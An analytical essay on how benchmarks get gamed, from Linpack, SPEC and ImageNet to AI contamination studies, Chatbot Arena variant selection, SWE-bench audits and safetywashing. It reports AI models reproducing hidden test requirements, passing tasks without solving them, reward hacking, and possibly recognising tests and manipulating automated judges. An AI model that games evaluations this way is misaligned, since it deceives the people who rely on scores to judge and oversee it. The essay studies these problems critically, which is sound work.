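| | Linpack | SPEC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The whole calculation | Source code and input data | Training images and validation labels, but not the official test labels |
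| Who gained from a high score | Laboratories and their suppliers | Processor and server makers | Researchers and AI companies |
| Cheapest way to raise it | A larger problem and tuned software | A compiler optimisation for one program | Tuning on the validation images |
| What was inflated | Little, if read as dense 64-bit speed; more, if read as general speed | Composite scores, by 9 to 30 percent in the best-known cases | Accuracy, by at most about 5 points from reuse, plus an unknown amount from labelling quirks |
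| What people built differently | Possibly machines with too much arithmetic for their memory | Compilers; the effect on chips is unproven | Larger neural networks, though data and GPUs also drove this |
| Time to a correction | 20 years to the proposal for HPCG; HPL still ranks the main list | 3 years to drop matrix300; 7 years to rule on xalancbmk | 9 years to a fresh test set; most papers still use the old labels |

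In each case, entrants relied heavily on changes that took much less time than designing a chip. The evidence is also strongest for these quick changes, because anyone can inspect the code a compiler produces. A benchmark's effect on chip design is harder to establish, since we can't know for certain what a designer would have built without it.

### What happens when only one task counts

Economists study this problem with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) rewards another (the agent) for work it cannot fully observe. In the standard model, the agent has one task. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave the agent several, so that a reward for one could draw effort away from the others. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores, which critics expected to take lesson time away from curiosity and creative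 thinking.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes two simple kinds of mismatch between value and score, where a₁ and a₂ are the effort an agent spends on two tasks. If value is a₁ + a₂ but the score is only a₁, the agent has no incentive to work on the second task. If value is only a₁ but the score is a₁ + a₂, the agent has an incentive to do worthless work. In a benchmark, leaving out something valuable encourages a priority shift, and counting something worthless encourages score inflation.

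Here is an example of the priority shift. A chip company can work on arithmetic (a) or memory (m), and the benchmark measures only arithmetic. Customers already pay the company 4 for each unit of effort on either task, and a high score earns it an extra b for each unit spent on arithmetic. The company's costs are

cost = ⅔(a² + am + m²)

The middle term, am, makes each task more expensive as the company does more of the other, because both need the same engineers. The company earns the most when one more unit of effort on either task costs exactly what it brings in. This gives a = 2 + b and m = 2 − b/2. Suppose users' programs need both fast arithmetic and fast memory, so that the chip's value to them is a × m.

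| Reward for the score (b) | Arithmetic effort (the score) | Memory effort | Value to users | Value if the tasks did not compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A small reward helps users. Beyond b = 1, the score keeps rising while value to users falls, even though the whole gain in the score comes from faster arithmetic. The best reward would be even smaller if the table subtracted the company's costs, which rise with b.

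The last column uses a cost of a² + m², without the middle term. Memory effort stays at 2 and value rises throughout, so in this example the damage comes entirely from competition between the tasks. Gibbons makes the same simplification in his model and notes that it leaves out a potentially important case. How much a benchmark distorts priorities therefore depends partly on whether a company can hire more engineers or has to move the ones it has.

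Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward for a measurable task can be zero, even when it can be measured perfectly. They use this to explain why home-remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder who hurried to earn the bonus might neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which are hard to write into a contract.

A benchmark's publisher cannot apply this advice directly, because buyers, funders and the press set the reward for a high score. SPEC can change its programs or their weights, but it cannot make vendors care less about the result. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage was NCSA's decision to keep Blue Waters off the TOP500 and judge it on scientific applications.

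### Cheap gains and misleading correlations

Score inflation is worst when a trick raises the score a lot for little effort. In Gibbons's model, the agent puts effort into each task in proportion to how much a unit of that effort raises the score. Suppose a unit of work on a compiler trick raises the score three times as much as a unit of work on real speed. The company then does three times as much work on the trick. Since each unit of that work also counts three times as much, the trick adds nine times as much to the score as the real work does, and 90 percent of the gain is inflation, whatever the size of the reward.

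Gibbons also explains a result by the economist George Baker, who showed that a measure can be highly correlated with value and still be a poor target. How well a measure works as a target depends on whether the actions that raise it also raise value. For example, a company's accounting earnings and share price both rise and fall with the economy, but a manager paid for earnings has a reason to neglect long-term investments.

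The same objection applies to the correlation between HPL and HPCG. The correlation makes HPL a reasonable guide to which existing machine is faster, but it doesn't show that a laboratory with a fixed budget would get a good HPCG score by designing its machine for HPL.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to AI benchmarks with many questions. A benchmark designer chooses how much each question counts, and a company then decides what to improve. For a single question, the best weight is

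v = xw / (x + rs)

Here w is the social value of improving the answer, x is how easily the company can improve it, s is the random variation in the result, and r is the company's aversion to risk. If x equals rs, the question should get half the weight its social value alone would justify, because a noisy score makes a cautious company less willing to invest. Most AI benchmarks use a plain average, which gives every question the same weight and so steers companies towards whatever they can improve easily. But the model counts every gain on a question as equally valuable, whether the company taught its system the subject or only the answer, so it cannot account for scores inflated by teaching answers.

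Companies can also try to change the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models companies that can invest in real quality, in optimisation for the benchmark, or in persuading its designers to give more weight to what they already do well. In this model, persuasion becomes more worthwhile as more depends on the score. SPEC's members include companies whose processors it ranks, and NVIDIA would gain if the TOP500 accepted emulated 64-bit arithmetic.

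A shared score need not make all products alike. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model companies that compete across several skills. Companies with identical abilities can end up building identical products. But in one example with two companies and two skills, each company is four times as productive as its rival at a different skill, and each works only on the skill it is better at. In data from LM Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, developers improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept some distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused either pattern.

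### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Each of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant separate has a parallel in these histories.

In the regressional variant, anyone who picks the highest score also picks the measurement errors that raised it, as Baidu's team could have done with its 200 ImageNet submissions. This happens with any imperfect measure, though the effect on ImageNet was small.

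The damage from selection also depends on how large the errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law "weak" when optimizing a measure too far merely fails to help the goal, and "strong" when it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. On this reasoning, SPEC is probably more exposed than ImageNet, because a SPEC ratio has no upper limit, as libquantum showed, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

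The extremal variant arises when people push a measure beyond the range in which it used to work. HPL scores depend little on memory speed, and this mattered more once arithmetic had become far faster than memory. ImageNet's labels may have failed in a similar way once models were strong enough to learn the flaws in the labels.

In the causal variant, the people who set the goal intervene in a way that breaks the link between the score and the goal. Researchers did this when they copied the training settings of the Inception networks. ImageNet accuracy had been a good sign of how useful a network would be on other pictures when the networks were trained the same way, but it stopped being one when their training varied.

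The adversarial variant involves someone with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. SPEC's benchmark specials are similar, because buyers wanted fast computers and vendors wanted high scores.

Knowing which variant is present helps because the remedies differ. A larger test set reduces errors due to chance but does not stop a compiler from recognising the test, and a rule against such compilers does not make HPL measure memory speed.

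### Five predictions

The three histories suggested these predictions, so they can't also serve as independent evidence for them. Tests of AI systems can.

1. **Gains concentrate in the component that is cheapest to improve.** This is circular if "cheapest" just means whichever component improved most, so someone has to estimate the costs separately. Haupt and colleagues show one way to do it. They priced an example for supervised fine-tuning (further training on sample answers) at about 0.02 cents and a reinforcement-learning prompt at about 0.05 cents, and calculated what each kind of training would cost per unit of improvement on each question. The prediction fails if cheap and expensive components improve at about the same rate.

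2. **Rankings outlast levels.** If two systems are 5 points apart and their scores are inflated by 8 and 10 points, the order is still right although both scores are wrong. If they are only 1 point apart, the same inflation can reverse them. The prediction should therefore hold for systems of the same kind with clear gaps between them, and a fresh test that reshuffled such systems would refute it. It is least secure where one entrant has a trick that the others lack, or where the leaders are close together. On LM Arena, Raman and colleagues found, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53 percent between July 2024 and September 2026.

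3. **A fresh test of the same quality reveals inflation.** Scores should fall, and they should fall most for the entrants with the most opportunity to learn the old test. A drop that is the same for everyone isn't enough, because the new questions may simply be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. If models finished before the old test came out lose as much as later ones, inflation is probably not the cause. ImageNet itself counts against a strong version of this prediction, since the newest models lost slightly less than AlexNet.

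4. **Priorities shift most where buyers lack tests of their own.** In the chip example, suppose buyers can measure memory speed and reward it as generously as the benchmark rewards arithmetic. At b = 4 the company then puts 4 units of effort into each task, and value is 16 instead of 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to a similar difference in construction, where bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial contracts because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. The prediction fails if buyers with good tests of their own end up with products as lopsided as everyone else's.

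5. **Publishers retire a test only after entrants have compromised it.** A long series of results is valuable, and a new test breaks it. Gradual inflation is also harder to see than a documented trick or a leak of the answers. SPEC's treatment of matrix300 fits, but ImageNet's contest fits less well. Its organisers ended it when little error was left to remove, and the Baidu case had not stopped it two years earlier. Publishers who regularly replaced their tests before anyone had found a way to exploit them would refute this one.

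### Where the analogy is weak

Compiler writers had to study eqntott's code before they could speed it up, but a language model may pick up a test's answers from web pages in its training data without anyone intending it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) measures how exposed a leaderboard is by counting the fewest datasets a developer would have to train on to come first. MMLU, for example, has 57 subjects. If training on a subject's questions raised a model's score there from 80 to 100, a developer 2 points behind the leader on a plain average could take the lead by training on six subjects. Inflation on AI tests could therefore be much larger than the few points that reuse may have added on ImageNet.

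A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The compiler looked for the name "DONGARRA" because a programmer had written that check, but a capable model can work out from a task's wording that it is probably a test. This weakens the third prediction, because a fresh test won't expose the difference if the model recognises that one too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models trained to get high scores from an automatic judge of their answers. It considered those models too weak to manipulate the judge deliberately, but warned that later ones might, and that its results might then no longer hold.

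AI companies can also respond much faster than chip makers. A new processor takes years to design, while a company can retrain a model within months of a test becoming popular. SPEC left between 3 and 11 years between its suites, which would be far too long for a test that companies can learn in one training cycle. Frequent model releases do give researchers many more before-and-after comparisons than the history of processors does, and fast retraining may also make a mistaken priority easier to reverse.

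Linpack, SPEC and ImageNet are also famous because they lasted, and most benchmarks don't. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language. Many never came into wide use, and scores on a large fraction quickly approached the maximum. Even broad surveys tend to favour successful tests. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) covers 60 language-model benchmarks, and it includes those taken from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five reports.

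This selection could bias the comparison in either direction. If people abandoned many benchmarks because entrants had learned to exploit them, studying only the survivors understates how common capture is. If most failed because nobody cared about the scores, entrants had little reason to exploit them, and studying only the famous cases overstates it. The abandoned benchmarks could help settle this, but tests that few people used left few results to study.

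## Have the capability benchmarks that AI companies compete on followed the pattern?

The third prediction, that a fresh test reveals score inflation, is the easiest of the five to test on AI, because someone only has to write new questions. The best-known attempt concerns GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI released in 2021. One of them asks how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. By mid-2024 the best language models scored above 95 percent. The questions and answers had been online for three years by then, so some of that score could have come from contamination, meaning that test items or their answers were in the models' training data.

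### GSM1k

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a new test set for GSM8K, as Recht and colleagues had done for ImageNet. They commissioned 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, and kept them private. People wrote the problems without help from language models, and the researchers matched them to GSM8K's by the number of solution steps and the size of the answer.

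They also checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was probably no harder.

The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on GSM8K, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. Even so, Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them.

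*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap like this can also come from imperfect matching between the two sets of problems, or from models learning GSM8K's style of question. But imperfect matching should have lowered every model's score on the new problems, and some Claude models did slightly better on them. Learning one test's style of question also inflates the score.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company kept the test out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that strong models reason well enough to solve new problems even if they saw the old ones in training. If so, a model can be trained on test problems without having an inflated score.

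### More recent tests

The American mathematics exam AIME has new questions every year, so researchers can compare a model's results before and after an exam became public. *MathArena* (2025) compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams, using human results to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than expected, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so a 10-point difference is three questions, which could be luck for any one model.

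*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which models overtook human experts, so that each question referred to its subject indirectly. Six models' accuracy fell by an average of 7 points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. This is weaker evidence than GSM1k because indirect wording may simply be harder to understand.

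Newer coding models show larger drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which researchers had slightly changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8 to 68.0. Zhang and colleagues checked that people found their two sets of problems equally hard. Nobody seems to have done that for the DeepSWE tasks, so some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

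Kimi's reasoning provides more direct evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it appeared to include grading rules found only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for its predecessor. For example, a task on four-part harmony set no limits for the voices, but when asked to list its instructions, Kimi included all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

The same study tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. After answering a question, some went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this most. The researchers then marked every recited question wrong and recalculated each score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four to last.

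That penalty probably overstates the inflation, because a model may also be able to solve a question it has memorised. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows how ERNIE did on the questions it did not recite.

| Benchmark | Questions recited (%) | Original score (%) | Score with recited questions marked wrong (%) | Accuracy on the other questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
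| HumanEval (code) | 96.3 | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4 | 98.6 | 14.2 | 97 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 80.1 | 91.2 | 17.2 | 86 |

On GSM8K, ERNIE scored 92 percent on the questions it recited and 86 percent on the rest, so a fair correction to its score might be closer to 5 points than to 74. The correction might need to be larger, because ERNIE's training data may have included questions that it did not recite.

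### Chatbot Arena

A benchmark with no fixed questions should be harder to memorise. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena and now as Arena, users type any request and vote on the answers of two anonymous models. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which chess ratings resemble. If one model's rating is d points above another's, its chance of winning a vote is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

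A model with a 100-point lead wins 64 percent of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins 52 percent. The site chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models' ratings can be compared even if the models have never been paired. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

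*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

As with Baidu's submissions to ImageNet, choosing the best of many variants raises the score even if they are all equally good. Suppose 27 scores are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Each has a 97.4 percent chance of being less than 1.95 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance that all 27 are is 0.974 to the 27th power, or about 50 percent. The highest score is therefore more than 1.95 standard deviations above the mean about half the time, and on average it is 2.0 above.

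How many rating points that is depends on the number of votes. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation is about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 13 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure, about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. LMArena adds that the effect disappears as new votes arrive. If the original votes still count, another 3,000 votes would halve the effect.

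Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. With 10 variants, luck adds only 1.5 standard deviations, so a gain of 100 points would need a spread about ten times what 3,000 votes would produce. Most of that gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

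The researchers also ran a small experiment on the site itself, entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped, but the gap of four places on the leaderboard was still due to luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

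A company that picks the better of two different versions has made a real improvement, at least as Arena's voters judge it. LMArena considers this a good thing because a benchmark should help people find the best model. But Llama 4's first score was for a different model from the one developers could download. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version optimised for the benchmark, and the ordinary version, Maverick, did much worse when Meta submitted it later.

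The companies with the most models on the site also received the most data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of it and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 percent. LMArena accused them of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9 percent. But Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9 percent, so their total for open models was 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure.

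Training on Arena data can raise a model's score on a related test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that this does not show a model would gain as much on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge.

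The rules have changed since then, though companies may still test several private variants and need not publish all the scores. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now marks a score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after its release, which addresses the luck in pre-release scores. A company that previews a model on the site must confirm in writing that it will release the same one, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. This rule would have applied to Llama 4 if Meta had presented its entry as a preview. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

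### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it was at the time, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and hasn't broken anything else.

Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500 of them. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, 2024) presented the smaller set partly as a safety measure, because the company was tracking how well its models could work on their own. Scores on it were soon used for marketing too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes their spread through model launches, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI.

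In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138. Some tests required details that the task did not mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

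OpenAI audited only problems that were difficult for o3, so the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark is lower than in the audit. The 82 faulty problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the leading model had already scored 80.9 percent.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning mentioned a feature that the hidden tests required and that a later version of the software had introduced. Without those 31, its score would have been 6.2 points lower. The best published score had risen by only 6.0 points in the previous six months, so memorized answers could have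 accounted for all of that rise, although a few of the 31 may have been lucky guesses.

### The successors

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety adopted it for a dashboard that tracks AI progress, according to the center's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

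OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark five months after making it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found faults in 27.4 percent of the tasks, and that software engineers found them in 34.1 percent. For 9.4 percent of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests could pass an incomplete solution. The other tasks they faulted, about 25 percent of the benchmark, had different problems, such as missing requirements. To score 80.3 percent, the model must therefore have passed some of those tasks, either by guessing what the tests required or by remembering it.

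OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in tests by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other benchmarks. But Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark a month before OpenAI did, because some models had obtained the correct answers without solving the tasks. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can check them or calculate a score using only the sound tasks.

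No single benchmark has replaced the two. A second version of SWE-Bench Pro is in use, and AI companies also report results on internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on Expert-SWE, up from 68.5 for the previous model, but did not describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark called FrontierCode, in which the maintainers of open-source projects set the standards for acceptable code. The table shows six models' scores on the old and new versions, from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), with each model's new score as a share of its old one.

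| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | 83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | 80 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | 48 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | 55 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | 52 |

Cognition deliberately made the new version harder. Its official solutions change 67 percent more files, so lower scores on it don't show that the old scores were inflated. But the scores fell unevenly. Five of the six models stayed in the same order relative to one another, while SWE-2 fell from third to last. SWE-2 may have suited the old tasks unusually well, or it may just be worse at large changes.

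### Composite indices and time horizons

A single component can move a composite score a long way, as SPEC showed, even though an average of several benchmarks should be harder to inflate than any one of them. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, although neither product had changed. The index appears from these scores to be a plain average of three benchmarks. If so, replacing Codex's 31 on SWE-Bench Pro with its 64 on DeepSWE explains the whole rise.

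A time horizon is a different kind of single number. Evaluators give an agent tasks of many lengths, measured by how long a skilled person takes to complete them, and estimate the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The result is in minutes or hours, so it has no ceiling and is easy to explain to people who have never heard of SWE-bench.

The time horizon also magnifies score inflation. Suppose the odds of success (successes divided by failures) halve whenever the length of the task doubles. An agent that succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours. If familiarity with the tasks raises its success rate to 60 percent, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5 and the horizon from four hours to six. A gap as large as DeepSeek's on the altered coding tasks, from 62.5 to 75.8 percent, would multiply the horizon by 1.9. That is a serious error in an estimate of the horizon,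 but it has little effect on the trend, because the horizon has doubled many times, provided the inflation isn't growing.

Either measure could become the next headline number, but there is much less evidence that companies already tune their models to these two than to Chatbot Arena.

### Did real ability rise as well?

There is good evidence both that scores are inflated and that models have improved rapidly. The leading models did as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. The coding models that lost 13 to 16 points on altered tasks still solved about two thirds of them. Independent tests also produce partly similar rankings. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead the FrontierCode 2.0 results above and also came first in SWE-CoWork, a different group's test of agents in a simulated software company.

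The strongest evidence comes from outside benchmarks. AI systems have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and they could not have memorised proofs that did not yet exist. This rules out contamination as the main source of the progress. But a buyer can't use these results to judge whether a particular score of 80 percent should have been 70, because they came from the companies' best systems, often working on problems where success was most likely.

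Success on a benchmark can also leave out much of a job. Faisal (2026) reports in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* that the two leading agents in SWE-CoWork passed about 63 percent of the tests of whether their changes worked, but fully completed fewer than 8 percent of their assignments. These figures can be consistent. If each assignment had six independent requirements, an agent that met each requirement 63 percent of the time would complete about 6 percent of its assignments.

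### Have benchmarks changed what companies train for?

The clearest case is Meta's preparation of a version of Llama 4 for a leaderboard. Most of the other evidence is indirect. Companies that sell training material now describe benchmarks as a source of it. For example, Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* recommends the format of a benchmark in which agents rebuild a program they cannot read, because its many automatic checks provide frequent rewards for reinforcement learning.

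Researchers also judge training methods by benchmark results. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used twelve headline benchmarks to evaluate models trained on tasks written by experts, testing each model on the benchmarks for its field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that judging methods this way can lead to adaptive overfitting, the problem researchers looked for in ImageNet, even if every developer acts in good faith.

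If coding benchmarks have shifted priorities, models should be weakest at the parts of programming that the benchmarks omit. One such part is maintenance. Most benchmarks start each task from code that people wrote, so a model isn't penalized for writing code that is hard to maintain. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this code in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They gave agents the same later tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agents' own earlier changes. The success rate was 5.6 points lower on the agents' own code, and 14.0 points lower if all the earlier tests also had to pass.

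A shift in priorities would produce this kind of weakness, but agents might have it anyway, because maintainable code is harder to define and reward than code that passes a test. Even without SWE-bench, AI companies would also have trained models to program, since customers pay for that ability. Stronger evidence would be an internal record showing that a company chose one training plan over another because of a benchmark score.

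### How the five predictions did

1. **Gains concentrate in the cheapest component: plausible but untested.** Singh and colleagues' training experiment fits, because Arena data helped on an Arena-like test and on little else. ERNIE also recited nearly all of HumanEval but none of several other benchmarks. But none of these studies separately estimated how much each component cost to improve, so they can't confirm the prediction.

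2. **Rankings outlast levels: mostly right, except near the top.** Most of the order survived in FrontierCode. It failed where the prediction was least secure, among leaders a few points apart and where one entrant had an advantage the others lacked, as Llama 4 did. Published scores can mislead even without inflation, because companies test their models in different ways. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, observed that they made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at agentic coding than GPT-6, with Fable 5.1 far behind, and blamed the lack of detail about how each company had run the tests.

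3. **A fresh test reveals inflation: supported, and more clearly than for ImageNet.** On GSM1k the drops differed between families of models and were larger for those that seemed to have memorised more of the old test. The strongest models had little or no drop, so a company's opportunity to learn a test is a poor guide to how much its score is inflated.

4. **Priorities shift most where buyers lack tests of their own: undecided.** Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Many of those buyers could try a coding tool on their own software before paying for it. A proper test would compare coding with a field in which buyers cannot easily judge the results, and nobody seems to have made that comparison.

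5. **Publishers retire a test only after entrants have compromised it: right for SWE-bench, but not universal.** OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, when all the models it checked showed signs of contamination, and Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after models had exploited it. Cognition, however, replaced FrontierCode 1.1 while the best model in its comparison still scored only 54.6 percent, and gave the speed at which coding benchmarks reach their ceiling as one of its reasons.

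## What happens when the target is a safety score?

Unlike capability benchmarks, which reward an AI model for finishing a task, safety benchmarks count how often it does something it shouldn't. Some send requests that a model should refuse, such as for help with fraud, and count the harmful answers. Others count false statements, including TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that can prompt a model to repeat common misconceptions. Newer tests give an agent a task with rules and count the runs in which it cheats. Researchers call this reward hacking because a model can learn it when a flawed training task rewards an unintended solution. NIST, the US standards agency, warns evaluators that their own tests may have similar loopholes.

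AI companies quote safety scores when they launch models. In September 2026 OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and cited a new test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

Buyers and governments want such scores too. Peter Mattson, president of the industry consortium MLCommons, says in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that companies were adding AI to their products with no standard way to evaluate its safety. The British government tests models itself. AI companies have signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A sales page from the testing company Gray Swan, *The Evaluation Frontier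 Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers AI developers findings they can cite at launch and documentation that will satisfy regulators.

### Safetywashing

A safety score can rise because a model has become safer or more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled the scores so that each test had the same mean and variance. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the tests that varies most between models. It accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as a general capability score.

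Finally, the researchers compared the models' rankings on this capability score with their rankings on various safety tests. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
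| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user wants | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA ranked the models much as another capability test would. A company could train a larger model on more data, do no safety work, and truthfully announce a better TruthfulQA score. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain. Their example is BBQ Disambiguated, a set of questions that its creators included only as a contrast to their test of bias, but that Google DeepMind reported as a safety result.

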